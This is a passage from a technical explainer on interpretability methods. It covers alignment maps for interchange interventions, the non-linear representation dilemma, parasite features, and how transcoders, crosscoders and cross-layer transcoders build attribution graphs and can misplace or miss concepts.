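Rotations are a narrow class of maps. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if researchers allow every invertible function, almost any network that solves a task matches any algorithm for that task.

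The theorem has five assumptions. The possible inputs must be countable, as texts and digital images are. Different inputs must produce different activation vectors at every layer. For every possible answer, each layer must have some activation vector that leads the network to give that answer. The network must have enough layers and neurons to line up with the algorithm's steps, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer. The network must also solve the task.

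These conditions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues proved that transformers with random starting weights meet the second with probability 1, if their numbers have unlimited precision. They also ran 1.28 million inputs through their small equality network and found no two with the same activation vector.

The proof builds the alignment map one layer at a time, using the following idea:

1. Every input has its own activation vector, so the vector identifies the input.
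2. The map re-expresses these vectors so that each coordinate identifies the input on its own.
3. After a swap, one coordinate identifies the source and the others identify the base. Together they determine what the algorithm would output.
4. No ordinary input produces this mixture, so the map is free to convert it into any activation vector not already in use. It converts it into one for which the network gives the algorithm's answer.

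For example, take four inputs to the equality task. In input 1 both pairs match, in input 2 only the left pair matches, in input 3 only the right pair matches, and in input 4 neither matches. The map converts their activation vectors to (1, 1), (2, 2), (3, 3) and (4, 4). Replacing input 2's first coordinate with input 3's gives (3, 2). The algorithm takes "left differs" from input 3 and "right differs" from input 2, and predicts yes. The map therefore converts (3, 2) into any spare activation vector for which the network answers yes. It converts each of the other eleven mixtures into a spare vector that gives the answer the algorithm predicts.

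This map is a lookup table that carries out the algorithm itself and requires only that the network have an activation vector that produces each answer. The network's own ability affects the score only when the source and the base are the same input, because the swap then changes nothing. Suppose a network outputs yes for all four inputs, though some other activation vectors would make it output no. It gets two of the four identical pairs wrong, but the map can make it give the correct answer for all twelve mixtures, so it scores 14 out of 16, or 87.5%. With more inputs, identical pairs are a smaller share of the total, and a network that can't do the task at all could score close to 100%.

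The construction requires unlimited precision, because one number has to identify the entire input, as in an extreme version of the digit-packing code. A 16-bit number has at most 65,536 values, so a single coordinate on a real computer can't distinguish all possible sentences. So the theorem by itself doesn't show that researchers will run into this problem in practice.

### High scores without training

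The experiments are more worrying than the theorem. Sutter and colleagues trained a network with three hidden layers of 16 neurons on hierarchical equality, and it answered over 99% of questions correctly. They then compared three kinds of alignment map. One used the neurons as they were and another was linear, essentially a rotation. The third was a reversible network, which splits the activation vector into halves $a$ and $b$ and computes

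$$a' = a + F(b), \qquad b' = b + G(a').$$

$F$ and $G$ are small neural networks. However complicated they are, subtracting $G(a')$ from $b'$ and then $F(b)$ from $a'$ recovers the original vector. Stacking several such steps can make the map more powerful.

With linear maps, the score for the two equalities fell substantially in the third layer, possibly because the network had begun to merge them into a single answer. With the reversible network, the score was nearly perfect in all three layers. The most powerful reversible network also scored over 80% on an untrained copy of the equality network in the best of five runs, compared with about 50% for guessing.

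Sutter and colleagues also tested the Pythia language models on indirect object identification. In this task, a sentence introduces two people, such as Juana and Kristi, and ends with "Kristi gave it to", so the next word should be "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records whether the sentence repeats the first name or the second. The algorithm then predicts the other name. If the variable's value is instead taken from a sentence that repeats its first name, the algorithm predicts "Kristi".

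Only the two largest models, with 160 and 410 million parameters, learned the task. But Sutter and colleagues found near-perfect alignment maps for untrained models of all four sizes, so a high score from such a map is not evidence that a model carries out the algorithm.

The scores of simpler maps did depend on how far the model had been trained. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. An eight-layer reversible network scored close to 100% at every stage, including before training. One- and two-layer versions reached that level only later. Linear maps approached it only in the fully trained model, and their scores roughly followed the model's own accuracy.

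Sutter and colleagues couldn't formally justify concluding that the trained model stores the variable linearly, though they were inclined to. Linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so they too may learn part of the task. Comparing a trained model with an untrained one is still useful, because it shows how much of a score the map could achieve without any learned algorithm. But the comparison can also understate what a model has learned. The two smallest Pythia models scored lower after training than before, possibly because their activation vectors came to point in similar directions late in training, which makes information harder for the map to extract.

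Researchers therefore face what Sutter and colleagues call the non-linear representation dilemma. If they allow only linear alignment maps, they will miss variables that a network stores non-linearly, such as the places in an onion representation, but with no limit on the map, a successful alignment is not evidence that the network uses the variable. Interventions were supposed to settle what probes could not, but researchers still have to decide how complex an alignment map may be, just as they did for probes.

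### Does the map work on new inputs?

One reply is that the theorem only shows that a suitable map exists. That map may be impossible to learn from a limited number of swaps, and a map learned from some inputs may fail on others.

Two of the experiments by Sutter and colleagues support this. In one, they tested an algorithm for hierarchical equality that stores a copy of the first object instead of checking whether the left pair matches. By the theorem, a perfect map exists for this algorithm too, but every map they trained scored about 50%. The reversible network scored at most 55% on its own training swaps when there were 1.28 million of them, but over 99% when there were only 1,000. This suggests that it could memorise a small set but lacked the capacity for the full lookup table. In the other experiment, they used different names in the training and test sentences for indirect object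 identification, and the map scored low on the new names.

However, untrained networks also scored highly on swaps held out of training, so an ordinary random split is too weak a test. As with probes, the test data should differ in kind from the training data, for example by using new names or new sentence structures. This makes lookup tables much less likely, and it is probably the most useful of the replies. A failure is harder to interpret, because the model may have the variable even if a particular map didn't generalise.

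### Which maps to allow

Geiger and colleagues define implementation so that a network implements an algorithm only relative to a class of permitted maps, which they call translations. The class might contain only linear functions, or it might contain all invertible functions. Under this definition, the theorem refutes only the claim that every translation is acceptable.

Specifying the class of maps makes claims more precise, since "the network implements this algorithm under rotation" can be false even when "under some map" is trivially true. But the definition requires only a "suitable" class, without identifying one. The usual argument for linear maps is that later layers can easily read linear codes. This doesn't settle the choice, because a few neurons are enough to decode some non-linear codes.

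Geiger and colleagues describe a circuit that shows how much depends on the choice. It solves hierarchical equality with two intermediate bits. $D_1$ is 1 if the left pair matches, and $D_2$ is already the final answer. The circuit copies $D_2$ to its output, so no later step uses $D_1$. The same information can be written as $D_1$ and $D_1 \leftrightarrow D_2$, where $\leftrightarrow$ gives 1 if two bits are equal and 0 otherwise. The second bit is then 1 exactly when the right pair matches.

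Suppose the left pair matches in the base input and the right pair differs. Then $(D_1, D_2)$ and the re-expressed bits are both (1, 0). Swapping in the value from a source input whose left pair differs changes the re-expressed bits to (0, 0). Converting back gives $D_1 = 0$ and $D_2 = 1$, so the circuit answers yes, as the algorithm predicts. Every other swap also gives the predicted answer. The circuit therefore passes the test perfectly, but only because the re-expression changed $D_2$ directly, since no later step in the circuit compares the two pairs.

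No linear map of these two bits can do the same. Changing $D_1$ would have to turn no into yes for some base inputs and yes into no for others, but a linear swap shifts $D_2$ by the same amount in both cases. If a real network has merged the equalities into one answer by its third layer, this may also explain why linear maps did badly there and reversible networks did well. In that case, it was correct to reject the match under the linear restriction.

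Geiger and colleagues are more tolerant. They ask whether the circuit really implements the algorithm, and later allow that it represents sameness in an indirect sense. They hold that a part of a system represents a property if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information, and the part could misrepresent the property. $D_1$ carries the information, but the circuit doesn't use it. Treating the whole operation on both bits as the representation preserves the claim that the circuit represents sameness, but makes that claim much less informative about what the circuit computes.

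Another approach is to fix the form of the code in advance and leave only a few numbers to learn, as Csordás and colleagues did with the magnitude intervention. Such a hypothesis can fail, so its success is some evidence for it. But having few parameters isn't enough, because the re-expression of $D_1$ and $D_2$ has none and still produces a false match. The choice of form also needs independent support, such as the gradually closing gates in the recurrent networks. Steering along a curve fitted to the activations has a similar advantage, because the researchers don't choose the curve by its effect on the output.

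### Parasite features

Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) showed in *Parasite Features* that linear maps, like non-linear ones, can match a model to an algorithm it doesn't use. Until then, researchers could reasonably suppose that only non-linear maps had this problem.

In one thought experiment, a language model chooses "is" or "are" according to whether the subject is singular or plural. Someone adds a neuron that is −1 for a masculine subject and 1 for a feminine one, but connects its output to nothing, so the model behaves exactly as before. A linear alignment map can now make it look as if the subject's gender decided whether the verb is singular or plural.

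To see how, consider what a linear swap of one dimension does to an activation vector:

$$h_{\text{new}} = h_{\text{base}} + \big(r \cdot (h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{base}})\big)\, w.$$

The map reads the difference between source and base along $r$ and writes it along $w$. These vectors can be any pair with $r \cdot w = 1$, so the map can read one feature and write another.

Let $x$ be the activation of the gender neuron and $y$ the position along the direction the model uses to choose the verb. The model outputs "are" when $y$ is above 0 and "is" when it is below. A sentence about a man is at (−1, −1) and a sentence about a woman is at (1, −1), so the model outputs "is" for both. Let $r = (1, 0)$ and $w = (1, 1.5)$. With the sentence about the man as base and the one about the woman as source, the difference along $r$ is 2, so the swap adds (2, 3) to the base and moves it to (1, 2). The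 model now outputs "are". Swaps between two sentences about men, or two about women, change nothing. Someone who saw only the outputs would conclude that the model has a variable for gender that controls the verb.

Sutter and colleagues call this a parasite feature. It joins a direction that separates the inputs to a direction that steers the output, although the model doesn't connect the two. They prove that a linear map can always join them if inputs of the same class lie close enough together along the first direction, compared with the distance between the classes and the distance that must be covered along the output direction.

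Rotations have less freedom, because they must read and write along the same direction. In the example, the best rotation uses a direction at 45 degrees to both axes, which moves the sentence about the man to (0, 0), on the boundary between "is" and "are". But if the gender neuron were −3 or 3 instead, the same rotation would move the sentence from (−3, −1) to (0, 2), and the model would output "are". *Parasite Features* proves a general version of this result too, under the stricter condition that the separation between classes is large compared with the model's activations along the output direction.

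### Grammar and addition in real models

Sutter and colleagues looked for parasites in real models, among directions learned in ordinary training rather than neurons added by researchers. They used a rotation followed by a linear map on just two of the rotated dimensions, and swapped one of those two. This is only slightly more flexible than a rotation alone.

Using the map, Sutter and colleagues found a "variable" in Pythia-1B that made a feminine subject take a plural verb. They measured its effect as a change in log-odds, where a score of 2.5 means the relative odds of the predicted verb form rise about twelvefold. The effect was generally stronger than with a rotation alone. In Qwen2-1.5B, the best layer scored 2.83, compared with 2.03 for a rotation. In GPT-2 Medium, however, the rotation scored slightly higher (2.53 against 2.46). They didn't examine the geometry in that model, but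 gender shouldn't control the verb's number there either, so the rotation's score is a warning sign for rotations as well.

Nobody would propose that gender determines whether a verb is singular or plural, so this parasite is harmless in practice. Addition is a more serious case because the proposed variable is plausible. Adding 27 and 64 requires carrying a one, but adding 18 and 11 doesn't. If a model has a variable for the carry, copying it from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 91 to 81. Llama 3.1 8B gets over 99% of two-digit sums right, but earlier work had failed to find the carry with a rotation. The slightly more flexible map succeeded with high accuracy, most clearly at layer 20.

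Sutter and colleagues give three reasons to doubt that the method has found the carry. The strongest is that the same method could make the carry change the answer by any amount from 1 to 9, with at least 96.6% accuracy for each amount. No sensible method of addition uses a carry to add 3. Since the map succeeds just as readily with absurd variables, its success with a change of 10 is very weak evidence that the network uses a carry.

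The second reason is the geometry of the two dimensions. Sums with and without a carry were separated along one diagonal, while the effect on the answer varied along the other. All ordinary sums lay in a region where the intervention had no effect, and the swap worked only by moving the activations out of that region. So giving a sum *both* coordinates of a sum from the other class should leave its answer unchanged. The parasitic map for gender had the same layout. But when the researchers looked for whether the subject is singular or plural, which does control the verb, ordinary singular and plural sentences each lay in the region that produced the matching verb.

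Finally, they removed the two dimensions, and the model's accuracy on addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing random planes left it at 99.12% on average, with a standard deviation of 0.13 points. This is weaker evidence, because models sometimes compensate for a missing part, and a fall of 0.3 points may not be due to chance alone.

*Parasite Features* doesn't define exactly when two directions are independent in the model's computation. It treats them as independent if either the features are unrelated in the training data or moving along one direction doesn't affect the boundary that the other sets. Gender and verb number meet the first condition. But the carry and a change of 10 are closely related in arithmetic, so the case against that variable depends on the geometry and on the absurd alternatives.

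An older dispute concerns a similar problem. In 2024, Makelov and others described "interpretability illusions", in which an intervention combines a direction that has no effect on the output with a dormant one that ordinary inputs don't activate. Wu and others replied that an intervention that uses a direction with no effect on the output isn't necessarily misleading, because a real feature may lie partly along such directions. That reply has less force against parasites, because the link between the direction that separates the inputs and the direction that steers the output is false, even though the first may be used elsewhere in the model and the second may be active in ordinary runs.

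### What linearity protects against

The linear restriction prevents some false matches, but it isn't a general safeguard. A linear map can't act as a lookup table for thousands of inputs, and it can't make one change raise the output for some inputs and lower it for others, as in the circuit with $D_1$ and $D_2$. But the algorithms in the gender and carry examples never require such opposite effects. One value of the variable always calls for a plural verb or a larger sum, so a fixed shift is enough. Rotations are safer mainly because they can't amplify a small difference between inputs into a large change in output.

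Testing on new inputs doesn't expose every parasite either. Sutter and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B sentences that described either entertainment or food with two positive or two negative adjectives. They trained a map to make the topic control the model's judgement of the sentiment, then tested it on nouns and adjectives absent from its training data. The map still raised the relative odds of the intended judgement about 37-fold. Testing on new words can expose a lookup table, but a parasite can pass because it uses broad directions that also apply to those words.

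A rotation can fail to find a variable, such as the carry, for at least two reasons: the model doesn't have the variable, or it stores it in a form that a rotation can't isolate. A more flexible map couldn't settle which reason applies to the carry, because even a small increase in flexibility produced a false match. Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that Llama may still represent the carry non-linearly, but we can't tell from these experiments whether it does.

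The most informative checks apply to both linear and non-linear maps. Researchers can train the same kind of map to find an absurd variable, and try it on an untrained network. They can also test whether an intervention still works when it produces only activations that ordinary inputs also produce. A non-linear map that passed these checks would be better evidence than a rotation supported only by a high score, though it would still have to work on new kinds of input.

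## How circuit methods that span layers record a concept

An interchange intervention tests an algorithm that a researcher has already proposed, but circuit tracing doesn't need one. It learns features without labels and then traces how features in one layer affect features in later ones. Sparse autoencoders are poorly suited to this because they describe the activation vectors before and after an MLP but not the MLP itself. The MLP's non-linearity means that the effect of a feature before it on a feature after it depends on what else is active.

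Dunefsky and colleagues (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, used a transcoder instead, which is a wide, sparse substitute for an MLP. It learns to predict the MLP's output from its input:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{in}} h^{\text{in}} + b_{\text{in}}), \qquad h^{\text{out}} \approx W_{\text{out}} z + b_{\text{out}}.$$

Each feature's strength is computed from one weighted sum of the input. The function $\sigma$, a ReLU or similar, sets the strength to zero unless that sum is large enough. The feature adds to the output along one direction, a column of $W_{\text{out}}$, in proportion to its strength. As with a sparse autoencoder, a penalty on the strengths keeps most features inactive.

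Fixed weights connect features in different layers. Suppose a feature in layer 3 writes along (1, 2), and a feature in layer 5 reads with the weights (0.5, 1). The dot product is 2.5, so the layer-3 feature at strength 2 adds 5 to the layer-5 feature's input, whatever else is active.

### Features that several layers compute together

Training a separate transcoder or sparse autoencoder for each layer produces many duplicate features. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of two features that persist through five layers and combine into a third feature in the middle layer. Separate dictionaries need 13 entries for these three features, and most of the connections between the entries show only that a feature persists from one layer to the next.

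A feature is harder to identify when several layers compute it together. Each MLP adds its output to the residual stream, so two consecutive MLPs can work almost in parallel. For example, layer 5 might write 0.6 of a feature and layer 6 the other 0.4, both using information from layer 4. Neither contribution depends on the other, so the two MLPs act like a single MLP with twice as many neurons. Lindsey and colleagues call this cross-layer superposition and consider it natural in a model with more layers than a computation has steps. Someone studying one layer at a time would find two weak features instead of one.

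### Crosscoders

A crosscoder learns one dictionary for several layers at once. In its basic form, each feature reads from all $L$ layers, has a single strength for each token, and writes to every layer:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} W_{\text{in}}^{\ell} h_\ell + b_{\text{in}}\Big), \qquad \hat h_\ell = W_{\text{out}}^{\ell} z + b_{\text{out}}^{\ell}.$$

The direction along which a feature writes can differ from layer to layer. A crosscoder therefore identifies a feature by the inputs that activate it, and not by its direction. Training minimises

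$$\sum_{\ell} \|h_\ell - \hat h_\ell\|^2 + \lambda \sum_j z_j \sum_{\ell} \|W_{\text{out},j}^{\ell}\|,$$

where $W_{\text{out},j}^{\ell}$ is the vector that feature $j$ writes to layer $\ell$. The length of that vector, the decoder norm, shows how strongly the feature is present in the layer, so researchers can use the norms to date a feature.

In an 18-layer model, Lindsey and colleagues found that most features peaked in one layer and faded in the layers around it, often gradually. The features' directions also changed considerably between layers, even where the norm stayed high. The gradual build-up fits cross-layer superposition, but the researchers point out that one layer might instead produce a feature that the next layer amplifies. Their crosscoder described the whole model with far less duplication than separate autoencoders, but needed about twice as much computation to reach the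 same training loss.

A feature that reads from every layer is hard to fit into a causal account, because its strength in layer 3 may depend on activations in layer 15. A weakly causal crosscoder avoids this by having each feature read from one layer and write only to that layer and later ones.

### Cross-layer transcoders and attribution graphs

A cross-layer transcoder combines the two ideas. Its features read from the residual stream at one layer and help to predict the outputs of the MLPs in that layer and all later ones. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, write this as

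$$a^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell} x^{\ell}), \qquad \hat y^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell} a^{\ell'},$$

where $x^\ell$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and $\hat y^\ell$ is the predicted output of that layer's MLP. JumpReLU leaves a number unchanged if it is above a learned threshold and otherwise replaces it with zero.

Replacing every MLP with these predictions gives a replacement model, but its errors build up from layer to layer. To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore add the difference between the MLP's real and predicted outputs at every layer and token. They also hold the attention patterns and normalisation denominators at their values from the original run. The resulting local replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes that this holds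 only for the given input, because the error terms are specific to it. The corrections guarantee this match, so it isn't evidence that the two models compute the output in the same way.

An attribution graph is a map of the local replacement model. Its nodes are the active features, the tokens of the prompt, the error terms and the candidate outputs. The edge from a feature $s$ to a later feature $t$ has the weight

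$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} \big(W_{\text{dec},s}^{\ell_s \to \ell}\big)^{\!\top} J_{\ell \to \ell_t}\, W_{\text{enc},t}^{\ell_t}.$$

Here $J$ describes how the residual stream and the frozen attention heads carry a vector from one layer and token to another. The edges into a feature add up to its input before the threshold, so each edge shows how much its source contributed.

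Error nodes have edges going out but none coming in, because they represent whatever the features did not reconstruct. They can therefore hide the source of a model's behavior. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a scrambled-letter request for malware, the model refused, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were errors, so the researchers could not trace where the refusal came from.

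Freezing attention also means that the graph doesn't explain why the model attended to a given token. For example, after a text that mentions "Aunt Sally", the model completes a second "Aunt" with "Sally". The graph shows an edge from the first "Sally" to the answer, but it doesn't show that the model attended to "Sally" because "Aunt" came before it, which is the match an induction head makes.

Freezing normalisation matters for codes that use a vector's size. Suppose normalisation divides a vector by its length, so (3, 4) becomes (0.6, 0.8). If an intervention doubles the first entry, the real model turns (6, 4) into about (0.83, 0.55), but the frozen version still divides by 5 and gives (1.2, 0.8). Ameisen and colleagues suspect that this freezing is why their local replacement model often gets the size of an intervention's effects badly wrong.

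### How faithful the graphs are

In the hardest test that Ameisen and colleagues ran, they used the replacement model without error terms or frozen parts. With 10 million features, it predicted the same next token as the original 18-layer model on 50% of prompts. The test included only prompts that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence, so very easy ones didn't raise the score. The reconstruction error was about 11.5%, with an average of 88 features active per token. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the error was 21.7%, even with 30 million features and 235 active per token.

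The graphs also received two scores. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that comes from the prompt's tokens rather than from error nodes. The completeness score gives partial credit by measuring how much of the input to the important nodes does not come from errors. The table compares the two kinds of transcoder on example prompts, but the path length comes from a different prompt than the scores.

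| Graph of the 18-layer model | Cross-layer transcoder | Separate transcoders |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement score | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| Completeness score | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Average path length from prompt to output | 2.3 | 3.7 |

To check the graphs against the original model, Ameisen and colleagues removed features one at a time and measured the effect on later features. The graphs' predictions had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effects. They acknowledge that part of this agreement is nearly automatic, because with attention frozen, the direct effect of one feature on another passes through the same fixed weights in both models. Knock-on effects are a better test, so they also compared the two models' full responses to a change. The directions of the responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 one layer later, but the agreement got much worse over further layers, so a graph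 is more reliable about neighbouring steps than about a long chain.

### When short paths are wrong

Shorter paths are easier to understand, but the model may compute its answer through longer ones. On an analogy whose answer is "Denmark", the separate transcoders showed a chain of seven "Copenhagen" features, which the cross-layer transcoder merged into features in layer 1. According to Ameisen and colleagues, the separate transcoders also showed "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" features reinforcing each other from layer to layer, which the merged graph can't show. If these features also reinforce each other in the original model, the merged graph is unfaithful.

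Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, tested a cross-layer transcoder on a network whose mechanism they knew because they had set its weights by hand. The network computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), using four neurons in the first layer to compute the XORs and one in the second to combine them. The cross-layer transcoder reconstructed both layers perfectly without activating any second-layer features. It had learned a lookup table of eight first-layer features, four of which responded to the four inputs for which the answer is true, and these features wrote the final answer directly to the second layer. Separate transcoders for each layer recovered both steps of the computation.

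The sparsity penalty encourages this shortcut. Ameisen and colleagues join all of a feature's write vectors into one vector and penalise its length. If a feature writes a vector of length 1 to each of nine layers, the joined vector has length 3, while the lengths for nine separate features, each writing to one layer, would add up to 9. Lange and colleagues suggest adding up the lengths layer by layer instead, as the crosscoder loss does, but they haven't tested this. One reader who tried it on Qwen 3 reported little difference in how the active features were spread over the layers.

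The evidence from language models is less direct. In GPT-2, a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while separate transcoders had similar numbers throughout. In Gemma 2 2B, the two methods gave different explanations of how the model completes the MIT software licence with the word "sell". The cross-layer graph looked like pure memorisation, but the other graph included a general feature for lists of present-tense verbs. Steering against that feature changed "sell" to "selling", and had a similar effect on a licence the researchers had made up. This is decent evidence that the model uses the feature and that the cross-layer transcoder missed it. Lange and colleagues say they can't be sure which graph is right, because nobody knows the model's true circuit.

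They also propose distinguishing cross-layer superposition from a multi-step computation by blocking only the information that the later layer receives from the earlier one. If the layers were working in parallel, the behaviour should survive. In the XOR network, blocking the connection destroys the behaviour.

### Newer evaluations and successors

Chris Olah argued in a 2025 note in the Transformer Circuits Thread that even a separate transcoder can match an MLP's outputs by a different mechanism, just as different sorting algorithms return the same list. He suggested that comparing Jacobians, which show how much each output changes when each input changes slightly, might help.

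*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) found that the cosine similarity between a transcoder's Jacobian and the MLP's was only about 0.3 on Gemma 3 4B. Nearly all of that similarity came from features that closely copied a single MLP neuron. The other features alone gave a similarity of about 0.05. The copies were also much more likely to reappear when the researchers retrained the transcoder from a different random start. In a dictionary of a million features, only about 22,000 reappeared.

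Shabalin and Piotrowski then replaced the transcoder with the MLP's own most active neurons, followed by a trained linear map. This kept the model's predictions closer to the original but reconstructed the MLP's output less accurately, so some of what transcoders reconstruct seems to have little effect on the model's behaviour. Ameisen and colleagues, who didn't use a linear map, had found neurons worse on both measures. Shabalin and Piotrowski's results are the strongest evidence so far against taking every transcoder feature as a feature of the model, though a Jacobian describes only the effect of very small changes. Their results for cross-layer transcoders are preliminary. In two models, features that wrote more to later layers resembled individual neurons less, which they take as a sign that those writes don't follow the model's own computation.

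Other groups have made the method easier to use. *CLT-Forge* (2026), an open library, reports replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness of 0.95 on GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B, with 70–80% of the variance explained. These scores are hard to compare with the earlier ones because the models and prompts differ. Training on the Llama model took 17 hours on eight H100 processors. A cross-layer transcoder of that size has about 20 billion weights, according to a formula from Barez and colleagues, while the model it describes has a little over one billion.

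*Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends the approach to models that also process images, using separate transcoders and an error node for each MLP. *DifFRACT* (2026) applies it to an image generator. It replaces 32 MLPs at once, without error terms, and compares the resulting images with the originals on 512 prompts. This is a much better test of a replacement model than checking agreement on a single prompt, where error terms guarantee that the outputs match. Barez and colleagues warn that most reported fidelity results come from small models and short texts, and that fidelity is lower for arithmetic and complex reasoning.

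### The linear assumptions that remain

Circuit methods that span layers can represent non-linear computation, but they assume that features are stored linearly. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) describe a crosscoder feature as reading activations through a linear probe followed by a threshold. Each feature writes along one fixed direction in each layer. Its strength only scales that contribution, and the contributions of different features add together.

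A crosscoder relaxes the common assumption that a feature keeps the same direction across layers. Within each layer, it assumes as much linearity as a sparse autoencoder, so it can cover a curve with several features, as described earlier, but cannot represent the curve with a single feature.

The threshold adds only limited flexibility. Ameisen and colleagues derive a "parallelogram constraint". If a feature is active on the inputs $x + y$ and $z + w$, it must also be active on $x + w$ or $z + y$, because the feature's pre-threshold values for the first pair of inputs have the same total as those for the second pair. A single feature therefore can't detect that two numbers add up to 5. If it responded to 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it would also have to respond to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. Claude 3.5 Haiku's graphs instead contain intermediate features, such as one for a number ending in 6 plus a number ending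 in 9.

### An illustration: dating a concept stored by magnitude

The same constraint determines what happens to a magnitude code. In an invented example based on the four-number version of BlueDot's puzzle, an early layer holds a number $t$. The sign of $t$ shows whether a text mentions a food, and its size is 1 if the text mentions a country and 3 if it doesn't. An MLP then computes $c = 2 - |t|$, and the later layer holds only $c$, which is 1 if the text mentions a country and −1 if it doesn't.

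No single threshold unit can pick out the texts with a country, where $t$ is −1 or 1. A weighted sum's values at −1 and 1 add up to the same total as its values at −3 and 3, so a unit that is active on both inner values is also active on at least one outer value. By the same argument, no unit can pick out just the two outer values.

A transcoder can still reproduce the MLP perfectly with two features, $P = \mathrm{ReLU}(t - 1)$ and $N = \mathrm{ReLU}(-t - 1)$.

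| Food | Country | $t$ | $P$ | $N$ | $c = 1 - P - N$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| yes | no | 3 | 2 | 0 | −1 |
| no | yes | −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| no | no | −3 | 0 | 2 | −1 |

The MLP itself could use the neurons $\mathrm{ReLU}(t)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-t)$, but their total strength averages 2, compared with 1 for $P$ and $N$, so the sparsity penalty favours $P$ and $N$. A researcher would label $P$ "food but no country" and $N$ "neither food nor country". No feature represents "country", and when a text mentions a country, both features are inactive and the output is just the constant. Attribution graphs normally show only active features, so the graph for such a text would not show the concept at this step.

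A transcoder can also reconstruct the MLP's outputs perfectly without computing them the same way. If its JumpReLU units have a threshold of 2 and it multiplies their strengths by −2/3 when writing, it still gets all four cases right. But if an intervention moves $t$ from 1 to 1.6, the MLP's output falls from 1 to 0.4, while the transcoder's stays at 1.

A crosscoder trained on both layers can do something a transcoder can't, because it also sees the later layer, where the country is linear. It can learn the feature $z = \mathrm{ReLU}(c)$, which is 1 for texts with a country and 0 for the rest. To reconstruct the later layer, the feature writes 2 there, on top of a constant of −1. The best amount for it to write to the early layer is the difference between the two groups' average values of $t$:

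$$\frac{1 + (-1)}{2} - \frac{3 + (-3)}{2} = 0.$$

The country feature therefore has a decoder norm of 0 in the early layer and 2 in the later one. Someone who used these norms to find where the concept first appears would pick the later layer, although the early layer already determines the concept completely.

The crosscoder keeps the information in the early layer because two more features, $\mathrm{ReLU}(t)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-t)$, reconstruct $t$ exactly. They look like "food" and "no food", and when active, each has strength 1 if the text mentions a country and 3 if it doesn't. A researcher who recorded only which features were active would miss this difference in strength, but one who looked at the strongest examples of "food" might notice that none of them mentions a country.

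Whether training would produce a country feature depends on the penalty. The two food features could also write $c$ to the later layer themselves, as $2 - \mathrm{ReLU}(t) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-t)$. If the penalty adds up lengths layer by layer, as in the crosscoder loss above, it averages 4 without a separate country feature and 3 with one. If it instead uses a single length for the layers joined together, the figures are 2.8 and 3, so the country feature disappears. If the later layer also kept a copy of $t$, as a residual stream would, either penalty would be slightly lower without the country feature.

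In BlueDot's network, the country was encoded linearly one layer before it was encoded as a magnitude. In a transformer with the same sequence of codes, a cross-layer transcoder feature could read the country from the linear code and write it directly into the output of the later MLP that computes $c$. No feature would need to read $t$, so the graph would show a country feature acting directly on the later layer and omit the step in which the network reads the country from the size of $t$.

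### Late arrival or hidden representation?

Suppose a crosscoder does record the country as first appearing in the later layer. One interpretation is that this is correct. The early layer held a number that determined the country, but no weighted sum could extract the country until the MLP had converted that number. On this view, the crosscoder records when a concept becomes usable, which is what someone tracing a circuit wants to know. The other interpretation is that the network already represented the country in the early layer by the size of $t$, and the crosscoder recorded only a change of format.

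The decoder norms are the same in both cases, so distinguishing them requires other evidence. The date looks correct if no earlier layer holds the country linearly and if other parts of the network use the ingredients of $t$ for other purposes. The early layer would then contain only the ingredients of the concept, like the separate bits of an XOR. Freezing the output of the converting MLP and then changing the size of $t$ would also help. If changing $t$ no longer affects the network's behaviour, everything that uses the country depends on the linear version.

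If the behaviour still changes as it would for a different country, some other component reads the magnitude code directly, and the crosscoder's features leave out a representation that the network uses. A gap in the decoder norms would also suggest a missing representation. If a feature is strong in one layer, absent from the next and strong again in the one after, the network probably kept the information in another form, especially if it has no residual stream to carry a copy past the gap.

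The results from BlueDot's network favour a hidden representation, since the country was already encoded linearly one layer before the magnitude code, and interventions showed that the network used that code. If a crosscoder placed the country's first appearance in the layer after the magnitude code, it would miss the earlier representations and identify only the point where a linear readout could use the country again.

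## Where a concept is located when several layers compute it

In BlueDot's network, a concept changed its format from one layer to the next. A concept is harder to locate when many attention heads in several layers each compute a small part of it. Gurnee and colleagues found such a case in how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks.

### Counting characters

Emails, source code and court rulings often have lines of a fixed maximum width. To predict where such a line ends, a model has to compare the length of the next word with the space left. It receives each token only as a number, which doesn't encode the token's length in characters. In Gurnee and colleagues' main example, the maximum width is 50 characters, the current line has 42, and the next word, "aluminum", needs ten more with its space and full stop, so Claude predicts a line break. In a matching text about tin, the word fits and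 Claude predicts it. When the researchers rewrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters, Claude adapted to every width by about the third line.

The computation starts with a count of the characters since the last line break. The count lies along a curve, although a linear probe can predict it after layer 1 with an $R^2$ of 0.985. When the researchers averaged the layer-2 activation vectors for each count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a curve that twists through six dimensions containing 95% of the variance. On a straight line, 150 counts would need either very long vectors or tiny gaps between neighbours.

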